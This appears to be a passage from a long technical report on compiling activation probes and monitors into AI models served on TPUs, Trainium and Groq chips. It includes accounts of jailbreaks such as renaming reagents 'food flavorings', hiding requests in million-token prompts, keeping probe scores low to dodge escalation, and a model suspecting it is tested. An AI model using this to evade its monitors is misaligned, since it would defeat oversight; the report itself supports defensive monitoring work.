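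A probe that runs inside the compiled program can use values that never reach readable memory. OpenXLA, the open-source project that maintains the XLA compiler, lists a TPU program's inputs and outputs separately from its temporary values, which include activations. Software outside the program receives only the outputs. Because the compiler connects the probe to the residual stream wherever that value is, even within a fused operation, only the probe's score has to leave the chip.

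To log activations, the engineer returns the vector itself, so XLA has to treat it as an output. Transferring and storing it adds overhead, much as on a GPU. The DeepMind team's saved activations show that this works on TPUs, at least for research datasets and a single layer.

JAX also makes it easier to probe a model that is split across chips. In what Mandalapu calls the global view, engineers write the program as if it ran on one device, and the compiler adds the communication between chips. A probe written this way gets the complete vector. For a linear probe, XLA could leave the vector split across the chips. Each chip would multiply its piece by the matching part of the probe, and the chips would then add their results, one number from each.

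Steering works the same way. The engineer adds the steering vector in the function and makes the vector and its strength inputs to the program, so setting the strength to zero turns steering off for ordinary requests. A TPU therefore passes all four tests for access when the operator controls the model's code, although Google hasn't published anything about steering Gemini in production.

### Choosing the reading point in advance

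A researcher using a GPU can attach a hook to a loaded model, look at the result and then move the hook to another layer. This doesn't work on a compiled TPU program because Python runs while JAX records the function, not each time the chip executes the program. Google's tutorial demonstrates this with a Python print statement inside a compiled function. A hook attached after JAX has recorded the function has no effect.

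CUDA graphs cause the same problem on GPUs, but the operator can turn them off and accept slower inference. The nearest equivalent on a TPU is PyTorch's eager mode, which runs operations one at a time. Google was offering it as a preview in April 2026. It may suit research, but it is a poor choice for serving a large model. According to JAX's documentation, when a JAX program runs this way, XLA has to compile each small operation separately for every new tensor shape.

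The engineer must therefore choose the layer before compiling, and moving the probe to another layer means recompiling. A server may hold several compiled versions of one model for different batch sizes and prompt lengths, and each would need recompiling. Google hasn't published how long recompiling takes for a model as large as Gemini. The delay matters most when an operator is investigating something unexpected and doesn't yet know which layer to read. A probe that reads every layer avoids the choice but requires more computation per token.

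Updating a probe is much easier than moving it. The program can take the probe's learned weights as inputs, as it does the model's own weights, so the operator can replace them without recompiling if their dimensions stay the same. If attackers find a way around a probe, engineers could train a new version on the same layer and load its weights. They can change the alarm threshold even more easily, since ordinary software on the host CPU can apply it to the score.

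### Detecting cyberattack requests from one layer

The DeepMind team wanted to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. This is hard because attackers' requests resemble network defenders' requests, and both look a lot like ordinary programming. The probes run only on the user's input, which can include several turns of conversation. They use activations from a single layer halfway through the model.

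The simplest is a linear probe that averages its scores over the prompt's n tokens, where xⱼ is the activation for token j and w is the learned vector:

score = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ

An attention probe lets some tokens count more than others. It first passes each xⱼ through a small neural network to get a shorter vector yⱼ. Each of its heads has two learned vectors, q and v. The product q·yⱼ determines the token's weight, and v·yⱼ indicates how harmful it looks. One head computes

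Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ) (v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)

and the probe adds up the results from all heads.

In the team's MultiMax probe, each head takes the highest value of v·yⱼ anywhere in the prompt instead of an average, and the probe adds these maximums together. The rolling-means attention probe, which the team selected for most of its later experiments, uses the attention formula to average over every window of 10 consecutive tokens and keeps the highest result. The windows come from a simpler probe that McKenzie and colleagues describe in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*.

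All of these are tiny compared with the model. Google doesn't publish the size of Gemini's activation vectors, but Llama 2 13B, whose vectors have 5,120 numbers, gives an idea of the scale. A probe for Llama with a two-layer network of width 100 (the team's setting) and 10 heads would have about 524,000 weights. They would take up about 1 MB at 16-bit precision, compared with 26 GB for Llama itself, and the probe would add about 0.004% to the arithmetic for each token. It would fit in less than 1% of the TPU 8i's SRAM.

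The training set was also small, with 3,175 examples. The team trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. The type of probe mattered far more than the starting point. The performance gap between the best type and the averaging linear probe was over 13 times the typical gain from picking a good starting point.

### Harmful requests buried in long prompts

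Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, so an attacker can hide a short request in a large amount of ordinary code. To test this, the team filled prompts with whole software repositories and placed harmful requests at the beginning, at the end or just before the last repository. Harmless prompts built in a similar way averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Most of the probes had been trained only on much shorter prompts.

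Of the two older designs, the averaging linear probe missed 99% of the attacks and the attention probe missed 88%. The linear probe gives every token equal weight, so 100 harmful tokens among 900,000 harmless ones contribute only about 0.01% of the average. The attention probe can give harmful tokens more weight, but even if each harmless token had only a thousandth of the weight of a harmful one, the harmless tokens would together outweigh the harmful ones by nine to one.

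| Method | Attacks missed, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Attacks missed, multi-turn | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 5.35% |
| Rolling-means attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
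| Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 2.04% |

The paper attributes the attention probe's trouble to false alarms on long prompts, but its results show no false alarms on those prompts and a great many missed attacks.

MultiMax fixes the misses because extra code can't dilute a maximum. But a harmless prompt with a million tokens is more likely than a short one to contain a token that scores high by accident, and false alarms rose to 7.8%. A version with 20 heads flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. The rolling-means probe is a compromise that averages scores over ten-token windows. A harmful passage still dominates its own window however long the prompt is, while a single odd token is averaged with nine others.

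The team could also repair the ordinary attention probe by training it on long prompts, but that cost 22 times as much. The activations for the full dataset didn't fit in the TPUs' HBM, so the team had to keep moving them in and out during training. With vectors the size of Llama 2 13B's, one layer's activations for a single million-token prompt would take up about 10 GB. This extra training work doesn't burden the chip that serves the model.

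A third approach was to automate the search for probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs and independently produced variants of MultiMax. Its best probe had a weighted error of 2.53%, statistically indistinguishable from that of the rolling-means probe.

### Updating the score one token at a time

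The team shows that an attention probe needs to store only two numbers per head, even though each new token changes all the relative weights. Keeping every earlier token would be slow, and it would be awkward on a TPU because the stored data would grow with the conversation, while XLA compiles programs for fixed sizes.

Let A be the head's weighted average so far and Z the sum of all the weights so far. When a new token arrives, the probe computes s = q·y and u = v·y for that token alone. It then updates the two stored numbers:

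Z′ = Z + exp(s)

β = exp(s) / Z′

A′ = A + β(u − A)

Here β is the new token's share of the total weight. Suppose the first token has weight 1 and value 1, so A = 1 and Z = 1. If the second has weight 3 and value 5, then Z′ = 4, β = 3/4 and A′ = 1 + (3/4)(5 − 1) = 4. Computing the weighted average directly gives the same answer: (1×1 + 3×5)/4 = 4. In practice the probe stores the logarithm of Z, because the exponentials can grow too large for the chip's number format.

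After the update, the probe can discard the token's activation. Ten heads need 20 numbers in total, however long the conversation is. The rolling-means probe needs about 210 numbers, or less than a kilobyte, because it keeps the weights and values for the last 10 tokens and the best result so far. By comparison, the KV cache in Llama 2 13B grows by about 820 kilobytes with every token.

The probe's small state could also help with prefix caching, which hid most tokens from some monitors in the GPU tests. An operator could save the state with the cached text and resume from it when another request begins with the same text. The DeepMind team doesn't describe doing this, but the formula allows it.

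### Sending uncertain prompts to a language model

Even a good probe raises too many false alarms to act alone at Gemini's scale. The rolling-means probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short coding prompts and missed 8.6% of short attacks. If a service received a million such prompts a day and 100 of them were attacks, the probe would catch about 91 and flag about 7,000 harmless prompts.

The team therefore combined the probe with a monitor model in a cascade with two thresholds. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and as an attack if it is above the upper one. Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the prompts in between. The team chose the thresholds using validation data, and the best setting deferred about 8% of prompts to Flash, though an appendix gives about 3% for the same setting. Deferring more prompts made the results worse, because the probe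 was right about some cases that Flash got wrong.

The team puts the cost of the probe alone at less than one ten-thousandth that of a language model monitor. McKenzie and colleagues found an even larger saving for their own probes, which needed about a millionth of the computation that monitor models did. The cascade costs more than the probe alone because it sometimes calls Flash. According to the paper, it can make fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. If all prompts cost the same to check, that ratio implies that the cascade sends about 2% of them to Flash. At 8%, it would cost about one-twelfth as much as Flash alone.

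The evidence that the probe needs less computation than the language models is much stronger than the evidence for the claim, in the paper's opening pages, that it is also more accurate. In the main results, Flash has a weighted error of 2.04% and the rolling-means probe 2.64%, but the ranking depends on how much each kind of mistake counts. The team gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack. Under an earlier scheme that gave missed attacks even less weight, the probe had the lower error, at 0.88% against 1.32%. The error bars are wide in both cases, so the safest conclusion is that the probe comes close to Flash's accuracy with almost no extra computation.

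The cascade also asks little of the serving chip, since only the probe needs the model's activations and Flash can run elsewhere.

### How far the result carries

The published tests cover only prompts, so they don't show whether a probe would detect a harmful answer to an innocent-looking prompt, or whether it could stop an answer partway through. The update formula would let a probe keep scoring as Gemini writes, with little extra computation on the TPU, but the team leaves training on outputs to future work. Multi-turn attacks, in which the harmful purpose emerges gradually, got past the rolling-means probe about a quarter of the time. The team also says its methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. These are weaknesses of the probes and would be the same on a GPU.

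Google hasn't released accuracy or delay figures for the deployed probes, or said which design it uses. The deployment shows that probes can run in a large commercial service on specialized chips, but the published error rates come from laboratory tests.

Google also has unusual control, since it designs the chip, maintains the software and owns the model. But a company that rents TPUs to run an open-weight model can compile a probe into it in the same way, because Google supports JAX, PyTorch and vLLM on these chips.

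The method works only if the program can be rewritten, so it doesn't carry over to a chip with fixed circuits. The probe's megabyte of weights and few hundred stored numbers would take up little room on almost any large chip, so its size wouldn't be the obstacle.

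## Claude on Trainium, TPUs and GPUs: one monitor across several kinds of chip

Google can build its probes around one family of chips, which it designs itself. Anthropic runs its Claude models on chips from several suppliers, so one question may run on an Amazon chip and the next on a Google or Nvidia chip. A probe for Claude has to give nearly the same score on each. Anthropic tested such a probe on a month of real traffic, but didn't name the chips in its description of the test.

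### Which chips serve Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, an engineering report from September 2025, lists Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia GPUs and Google's TPUs as platforms that serve Claude to users. Anthropic named the same three in an April 2026 announcement about buying more TPU capacity. Later that month, it said in another announcement that it used more than one million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude. In the same announcement, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, referred to Anthropic's commitment to run its models on Trainium for the next decade.

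Anthropic's share prospectus adds AMD as a fourth chip supplier. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic has built software that assigns workloads to Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and AMD GPUs. Those workloads could include training and internal research, so this doesn't establish that Anthropic uses AMD chips to serve Claude to users. Anthropic's own statements do establish this for the other three.

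### A probe on every layer, backed by a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for stopping jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The system looks for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It is named after its "constitution", a set of written rules about permitted and forbidden content that Anthropic uses to generate training examples.

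The first generation used two monitor models, one for the prompt and one for the answer, and increased compute by 23.7%. Attackers found they could tell Claude to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which made the answer look harmless on its own. The team then tried a single monitor that reads the answer together with the prompt. This exchange classifier made successful attacks rarer, but it used 50% more compute than the original pair. To reduce compute, the team put a linear probe in front of it.

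At each token, the probe takes the activation vectors from all of the model's layers, joins them end to end and computes one score:

z = w·[x₁; x₂; …; x_L] + b

Here x₁ to x_L are the vectors from the L layers, w is a learned vector as long as all of them combined, and b is a constant. During training the team averages the score over 16 consecutive tokens, for the same reason that Google's rolling-means probe averages over ten. If one token scores 10 and the fifteen around it score −4, the average is about −3.1, well on the harmless side. If every token in a passage scores 2, the average is still 2.

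In use, the probe replaces the 16-token average with a running one:

m′ = γz + (1 − γ)m

where m is the previous average and γ sets how much the newest token counts. The server therefore has to store just one number per conversation. The team never trained a probe with the running average, so the probe runs with slightly different smoothing from the kind it learned with.

Each training label applies to a whole conversation, but a harmful conversation may open with several harmless sentences. Ordinary training would raise the probe's scores on those sentences too. To prevent this, the team weights each token's error by the exponential of its smoothed score. A token at −5 then gets about 1/3,000 the weight of one at +3, so the harmless opening has almost no influence on training.

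When the smoothed score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's, but only the probe has to run where Claude runs.

Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 as a shadow deployment, meaning its decisions didn't affect users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. Anthropic serves Claude on several kinds of chip, so the traffic probably came from more than one, although the company could have limited the test to one.

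Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to computation if it ran on Claude Opus 4 traffic. The paper's figures are consistent with this, since 3.5% of the first generation's 23.7% is about 0.8%. Nearly all of the extra computation comes from the classifier, which would make up a larger share of the total on a model smaller than Opus 4.

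| System | Computation added (first generation = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence, no probe | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and convincing, but the other improvements are less certain. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, measured against the 0.38% rate published with the original system. In the paper's own comparison, the first generation refused only 0.073% of queries, and both intermediate systems refused fewer than the final one. Testers found one serious vulnerability in the final system in about 198,000 attempts. They would have found 1.7 on average at the rate measured for the version without a probe,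 so the difference could easily be chance. The systems also guarded different Claude models.

The probe's most important property for hardware is its dependence on many layers. A probe that read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 let through about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, and every version that read fewer layers did worse. On a chip that exposed the residual stream at only one or two points, Anthropic would have to accept weaker detection or send more traffic to the classifier.

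Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that an attacker who keeps the probe's score low can stop such a two-stage system from sending the conversation to the stronger classifier. Their probes performed as well as a classifier 2% of the main model's size, but nobody had attacked those probes directly. The 1,700 hours of attacks on the newer system make its results more credible.

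### Why the score splits across chips

No single chip holds all the layers of a large model, so an all-layer probe might seem a poor fit. Anthropic splits its models across tens of chips or more. Collecting one vector per layer in one place would require moving 410 kilobytes per token in Llama 2 13B.

A linear probe avoids this because its score is a sum. Cut w into one piece per layer, w₁ to w_L, and the formula becomes:

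z = b + w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + … + w_L·x_L

Each term uses the activations of one layer. Suppose four groups of chips each run ten of Llama's 40 layers. Each group can compute its ten terms and send their sum as a four-byte number, so the four groups send 16 bytes per token. This doesn't require a separate message, because each group already passes the 10-kilobyte residual stream to the next and can send the running total with it. The last group adds b to get the score just before the model chooses its next token.

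The sum also splits within a single layer when each chip has part of the vector, as it could on TPUs. In another common arrangement, each chip computes a partial result p as long as the full vector, and the chips add these to get x. Then:

w·x = w·(p₁ + p₂ + …) = w·p₁ + w·p₂ + …

A linear probe can therefore run before the chips combine their results, when each chip has only a fragment. The engineer has to make sure exactly one chip includes the residual stream from before the layer. With the small neural networks in Google's probes, each chip would have to send a partial sum for every unit in the network's first layer, about 100 numbers instead of one.

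Anthropic hasn't described how its servers divide this work. The algebra shows only that they have no need to gather the vectors.

The monitor also needs very little arithmetic. Each number in each layer takes one multiplication and one addition, so a model with L layers and vectors of d numbers needs 2Ld operations per token. Cunningham and colleagues apply this to Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, and get about 377,000 operations by assuming 46 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Those dimensions appear to be wrong, since the released model has 62 layers and vectors of 5,376 numbers, which gives about 667,000. Even with this correction, running the small Gemma 3 4B as a separate monitor takes about 12,000 times as many operations, or about 8 billion per token.

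### Turning activations into text takes the whole vector

A probe tests for one thing, which its developers have to choose in advance. Some newer tools describe an activation in ordinary language, so an investigator can find problems nobody thought to look for. Their hardware requirements are very different from those of probes.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two modified copies of the model under study. The first, a "verbalizer", describes one activation vector in a few short paragraphs. The second, a "reconstructor", tries to reproduce the vector from that text. Training rewards descriptions that let the reconstructor get close to the original. By the end of training, the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the vectors.

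The verbalizer's prompt contains the vector in place of a token's embedding, so the vector must be complete, and a partial sum is not enough. If the vector is split across several chips, software has to gather the pieces and send the whole vector to the machine that runs the verbalizer. This transfer is easy, since the vector is only about 10 kilobytes for a model the size of Llama 2 13B. But the verbalizer is as large as the original model, so a 200-token description takes roughly 200 times as much computation as the one token it describes.

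The team described 50 randomly chosen tokens in each conversation to find out whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. At 200 tokens per description, that is 10,000 generated tokens per conversation. An operator could do this for conversations a probe had already flagged, or for a small random sample, but could hardly do it for all traffic.

The tool has produced useful leads. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had settled on the user's supposed native language well before it began to answer, so the team looked for, and found, training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. The descriptions also include many false statements about the text, so the researchers rely on themes that recur across neighbouring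 tokens and check them by other methods.

Researchers disagree about whether such tools reveal anything that isn't already in the text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested two older methods on factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. For comparison, the team gave an ordinary model the same questions and the input text, but no activations. The text-only model averaged 64% correct with Llama 3.1 8B, the same as the better of the two methods, and 68% with Ministral 8B, against 61%. The team also recovered much of the input text from the activations alone, so a verbalizer could be reconstructing the text and answering from its own knowledge. In a further test, verbalizers often supplied facts that they had learned but the original model hadn't.

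Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a model with the full input text would probably do well on their benchmark tasks. Their better evidence is an experiment that changed the model's behaviour. Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme that it had apparently planned to end with "rabbit". The team edited the verbalizer's description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's activations. The rhyme changed in about half of the attempts, so the description must have captured something the model was using. The experiment doesn't show how often a monitor with only the text would miss a problem that the verbalizer catches.

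If a text-only monitor works as well as one that reads activations, an operator loses little monitoring ability on a chip that can't export activations. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives reasons to expect that loss to grow. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey says these changes make it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

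### Tensor capture on Trainium

Anthropic hasn't published its method for reading activations on Trainium. AWS's *Tensor Capture Design*, part of Amazon's manual for its chips, is the best public evidence that software can do it. It explains how to save intermediate values while a model runs under vLLM on second- and third-generation Trainium.

The operator first lists the parts of the model to capture. Amazon's example lists all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B and the output layer. The software must attach a hook to each part before the model first runs, because PyTorch waits until that run to compile the model. PyTorch then traces the model's code and treats the hooks' copying operations as part of the model. Amazon's compiler turns the result into a separate program for each range of batch sizes or prompt lengths, with the copying built in.

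From then on, each run of the program copies the chosen values into a temporary store. When the run ends, ordinary software writes them to disk with the request's ID, the token positions and the phase (prefill or decode). Engineers can also capture a value from the middle of a layer, such as the attention output, by adding one line to the model's code. If the server uses speculative decoding, the tool keeps separate records for the main and draft models.

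AWS built this tool for debugging. An engineer runs the same model on a CPU and on Trainium, compares the saved values and finds the first operation where they diverge. The tool is unsuitable for live monitoring. It saves whole vectors to disk after each run and cannot score them or stop a request. When a model runs on several servers, the user has to collect the files from each one. Turning capture off stops the disk writes, but the copying operations apparently stay in the compiled program. The manual gives no figures for how much the tool slows inference.

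The tool also saves only the first vector that a module returns. If the Trainium version of a model returns the residual stream in two parts, as vLLM's Llama layers do on GPUs, that vector would be the wrong input for a probe.

Even so, according to the manual, Trainium meets the two most basic requirements for access: a program can materialize the output of every layer, and the operator's software can read it. An engineer could presumably write a live probe or a steering vector into the model's code, as on a TPU. AWS documents neither use, and nobody appears to have published measurements of the overhead of running a probe on Trainium.

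### The same probe, slightly different numbers

Moving a probe to another chip changes its input even when the model's weights stay the same. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order differs between chips, and even between batch sizes on one chip. Rounding also depends on the number format, and the common 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps only two or three significant digits.

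*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured how much this affects probes. Khatri trained 768 probes using three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, three batch sizes and three number formats. Each probe was trained under one configuration and tested under the others. The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not.

For probes that read the last token of the prompt, accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points. Accuracy can hide changes that cancel out, however, so Khatri also counted how often the same probe gave a different verdict on the same example in two runs:

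| Token the probe reads | All examples | Both runs wrote the same tokens | The runs wrote different tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

The probes were very stable, and most changes in their verdicts occurred because the model had written different text. When two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer then diverges. With bfloat16, changing only the batch size made a quarter of the examples diverge by the 20th token. With 32-bit numbers, the same change altered no tokens or verdicts.

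Anthropic's probe scores the answer as Claude writes it, so it may give different verdicts on the same question if two chips produce different answers. Each verdict may be right for its answer.

Khatri used only two kinds of Nvidia GPU, so the study doesn't measure the effect of moving to a TPU or Trainium. Its tasks also had much more balanced classes than misuse detection does. A system that refuses one query in 2,000 depends on a few extreme scores, and small shifts in those scores could matter more, so Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive.

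One combination, Gemma 3 4B in float16, failed completely because the model produced activations above 65,504, the largest number the format can represent. Most of the saved values were no longer valid numbers, and Khatri had to discard the results. Developers have proposed fixing this by scaling down the model's activations, but this apparently harmless change could break a probe. If an engineer halves every number in the residual stream, the normalization in each layer largely cancels the change and the model writes almost the same answers. But each dot product in the probe is half as large, so the old threshold no longer means the same thing.

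Anthropic has strict standards for equivalence across its platforms, but its stated goal is equal response quality. A probe needs a stricter standard, because two versions of a model can produce equally good responses from different activations.

Faults in compilers and servers can have much larger effects than ordinary rounding. Between August and early September 2025, three overlapping faults made some of Claude's answers worse. One was a routing error. Another, a misconfiguration on TPU servers, occasionally gave high probabilities to absurd tokens, so Thai characters appeared in English answers.

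The third fault began with number formats. Anthropic's models computed next-token probabilities in bfloat16, but XLA, the TPU compiler, converted some operations to 32 bits to save time. Operations that should have agreed on the most likely token then disagreed, and the program sometimes dropped that token. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024 and removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper bug in a fast method for finding the most likely tokens. The method returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

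These faults affected how Claude chose tokens, and Anthropic doesn't mention any effect on probes. But a probe is one more calculation in the same compiled program, and the compiler bug behaved differently depending on which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were on. Capturing activations to investigate a fault could therefore make it disappear. Anthropic's usual benchmarks didn't detect the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

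An all-layer probe has the same kind of precision problem, because it adds up hundreds of thousands of products. In bfloat16, neighbouring numbers between 256 and 512 are 2 apart. Adding a number smaller than 1 to a running total in that range would leave the total unchanged, however many times it was done. Engineers can avoid this by keeping the total in 32 bits on every platform, which takes almost no extra compute.

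### Checking a probe after a move

No developer appears to have published a standard test for moving a probe to another kind of chip. The evidence from Khatri and Anthropic suggests comparing the activations first, then the scores, then the error rates.

Both chips should process the same finished conversations, so that neither can wander off into different text. The set should include ordinary traffic, known attacks and long prompts, in batches of several sizes. For each layer, the engineer computes the relative difference between the old vector and the new one:

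r = ‖x_new − x_old‖ / ‖x_old‖

In Khatri's tests, changing the batch size in bfloat16 typically gave an r of about 0.01. A residual stream at half its usual scale would give 0.5, and an unrelated vector would give about 1 or more. Rounding differences grew very little from layer to layer, so a sudden jump points to a fault at that layer. Amazon's capture tool works well for this step, as long as both runs split the model in the same way.

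Small differences between vectors can produce a large change in the score if they line up with w, because the score changes by the sum of w·(x_new − x_old) over all layers. The engineer should therefore compare the scores directly and separate random scatter from a constant shift. Averaging over 16 tokens reduces independent random errors to about a quarter of their size but leaves a constant shift unchanged.

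The last comparison applies the old threshold on the new chip and measures how many attacks are missed, how many harmless conversations are flagged and what share of conversations is escalated. Measuring rare errors takes a large sample. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a million harmless conversations produce about 500 refusals, enough to notice a rise to 0.06%, while ten thousand would produce about five, too few to detect that change. Because both chips have processed the same text, counting the conversations whose verdict changed is more sensitive than comparing totals.

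The order matters because an engineer who finds too many refusals on the new chip could otherwise raise the threshold until the rate looks normal, even though the probe is reading the wrong vector. Adjusting the threshold makes sense only if the activations agree and the scores have shifted by a constant amount. If the ranking of conversations has changed, the probe needs retraining on activations from the new chip.

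An operator would notice upward drift in the probe's scores more easily than downward drift. Upward drift sends more traffic to the classifier and raises costs, while downward drift lowers costs and lets attacks through, giving nobody a reason to complain. Escalation rates for each kind of chip would give some warning, but the chips may serve different customers, so a difference in the rates doesn't prove a fault. Regularly running a fixed set of test conversations on every platform would make the comparison fair. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, and those runs could also record the probe's scores.

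## Nvidia's Groq chips: execution fixed in advance by the compiler

On a TPU or Trainium, an engineer adds a probe by changing the model's code and recompiling it. Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX system works similarly but leaves less room for late changes, because its compiler sets in advance the exact clock cycle on which every value moves. Nobody appears to have published a test of a probe on this system. Its design suggests that a probe would work, but that running it on the GPUs that share the work with the Groq chips would often be easier.

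### The system Nvidia presented in August 2026

Jonathan Ross, who had helped create Google's TPU, founded Groq in 2016. Patel, Xie and Nishball report in *Nvidia* (2026) that Nvidia paid Groq $20 billion to license its designs and hire most of its staff. Nvidia now sells Groq's third-generation chip, the LP30, in a rack called the LPX, which it presented in August at Hot Chips, an annual chip design conference.

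The LP30 has no HBM. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), each chip has about 500 MB of SRAM, so a rack of 256 chips has 128 GB. One Nvidia Rubin GPU has 288 GB of HBM. A model with 31 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about 62 Groq chips for its weights alone. In return, each chip can read its SRAM at 150 TB per second. The rack also contains slower memory, which the Groq chips reach through FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

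NVIDIA (2026) announced on August 24 that the LPX was in full production. Nebius, a cloud company, plans to be the first to offer it, followed by Groq's cloud service.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured the LPX running Gemma 4 31B at 3,431 tokens per second with a prompt of 100,000 tokens, about four times the speed of the next-fastest public service. The LPX had an advantage in this comparison because the firm sent requests one at a time to a private server, while the competing services were handling many customers. At 3,431 tokens per second, a token takes 0.29 milliseconds on average, so a monitor would have little time to run. An inline check lasting 0.1 milliseconds would add about a third to the time per token.

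### How the compiler writes the schedule

Most processors make many decisions while a program runs, such as which of two transfers uses a link first. Groq removed the hardware that makes these decisions. In Groq's *Determinism and the Tensor Streaming Processor*, the company describes a chip that executes "a predetermined script". The compiler writes that script in four steps:

1. It translates the model. Engineers usually start from a PyTorch model and export it to a standard format. Training slides from Groq (2024) show the compiler reducing thousands of kinds of operation to a few dozen.
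2. It places the model on the chips. As StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX* (2026) explains, the compiler divides the model into stages and assigns each stage to a group of chips, which keep its weights in SRAM.
3. It sets the timing. Data crosses the chip at one position per clock cycle, so the compiler can calculate a value's arrival time from the distance it has to travel.
4. It schedules the transfers between chips. The data needs no address label, because the receiving chip already has an instruction to pick it up on the cycle when it arrives.

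Suppose the program has to add two vectors, X and Y. The compiler times their release from two memory units so that both reach an arithmetic unit on the same cycle. The unit adds them and sends the sum onward. If the program needs the sum much later, the compiler includes an instruction to write it to SRAM. If the next operation can use the sum immediately, the compiler can leave that instruction out. The sum then exists only in the small registers between units, where other data soon replaces it. *Think Fast* (Abts, Ross and colleagues, 2020) presents avoiding the storage of intermediate results as one of the design's advantages.

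The chip can store any activation, but only if the compiler has scheduled the write. The compiled program therefore determines whether a value passes the first access test, materialization.

This is also why nobody can attach a probe to a running program. The probe would need its own instructions and free clock cycles, and the schedule includes neither. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026) reports that the chip has no branching, so the program can't jump to monitoring code either. An engineer has to add the probe to the model and recompile it. A small timing change on one chip could affect the schedules of many others. Nvidia hasn't published how long a large model takes to compile.

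### A probe with a known cost

The first-generation chip had all the instructions a probe needs. Abts and colleagues list multiplication, addition and the exponential function that attention probes use, along with instructions for writing a vector to memory or sending it to another chip. An arithmetic unit can use a value as it passes and let it continue to its original destination. The compiler could therefore schedule the chip to multiply the residual stream by the probe's weights as it passes through, without storing it first. The example program in Groq's training slides is a matrix multiplication followed by an addition, which is the same arithmetic a linear probe uses.

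The LP30 has the same four kinds of unit as the first chip, so a compiled probe should work there too, although neither Nvidia nor Groq has described one.

The time such a probe adds would be unusually easy to predict. Groq says the compiler can calculate a program's total running time before the program runs. An engineer could compile the model with and without the probe and compare the two times. If the probe fits into cycles when the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle, it might add no time at all. Engineers with earlier Groq chips could make this comparison without using the hardware. ALCF's *GroqView profiler and visualizer tool*, a manual from the computing centre at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, explains that compiling a model also produces a detailed account of its performance. Nvidia hasn't said whether LPX customers get a similar tool.

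Without branching, however, the program can't run a large probe only on tokens that a small probe flags. It has to run both probes on every token or leave the large one to another processor. The chip also can't stop an answer when a probe's score is high. Ordinary software on the host computer has to read the score and cancel the request. If that took 2 milliseconds, the model would generate about seven more tokens at the speed Artificial Analysis measured.

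The schedule fixes the order and timing of the arithmetic, so the same program produces exactly the same activations each time it receives the same input. This would remove the small numerical differences that made some GPU probes reach different decisions on identical prompts. The benefit would be smaller when GPUs do part of the work, because their results could still vary.

### How much SRAM a probe needs

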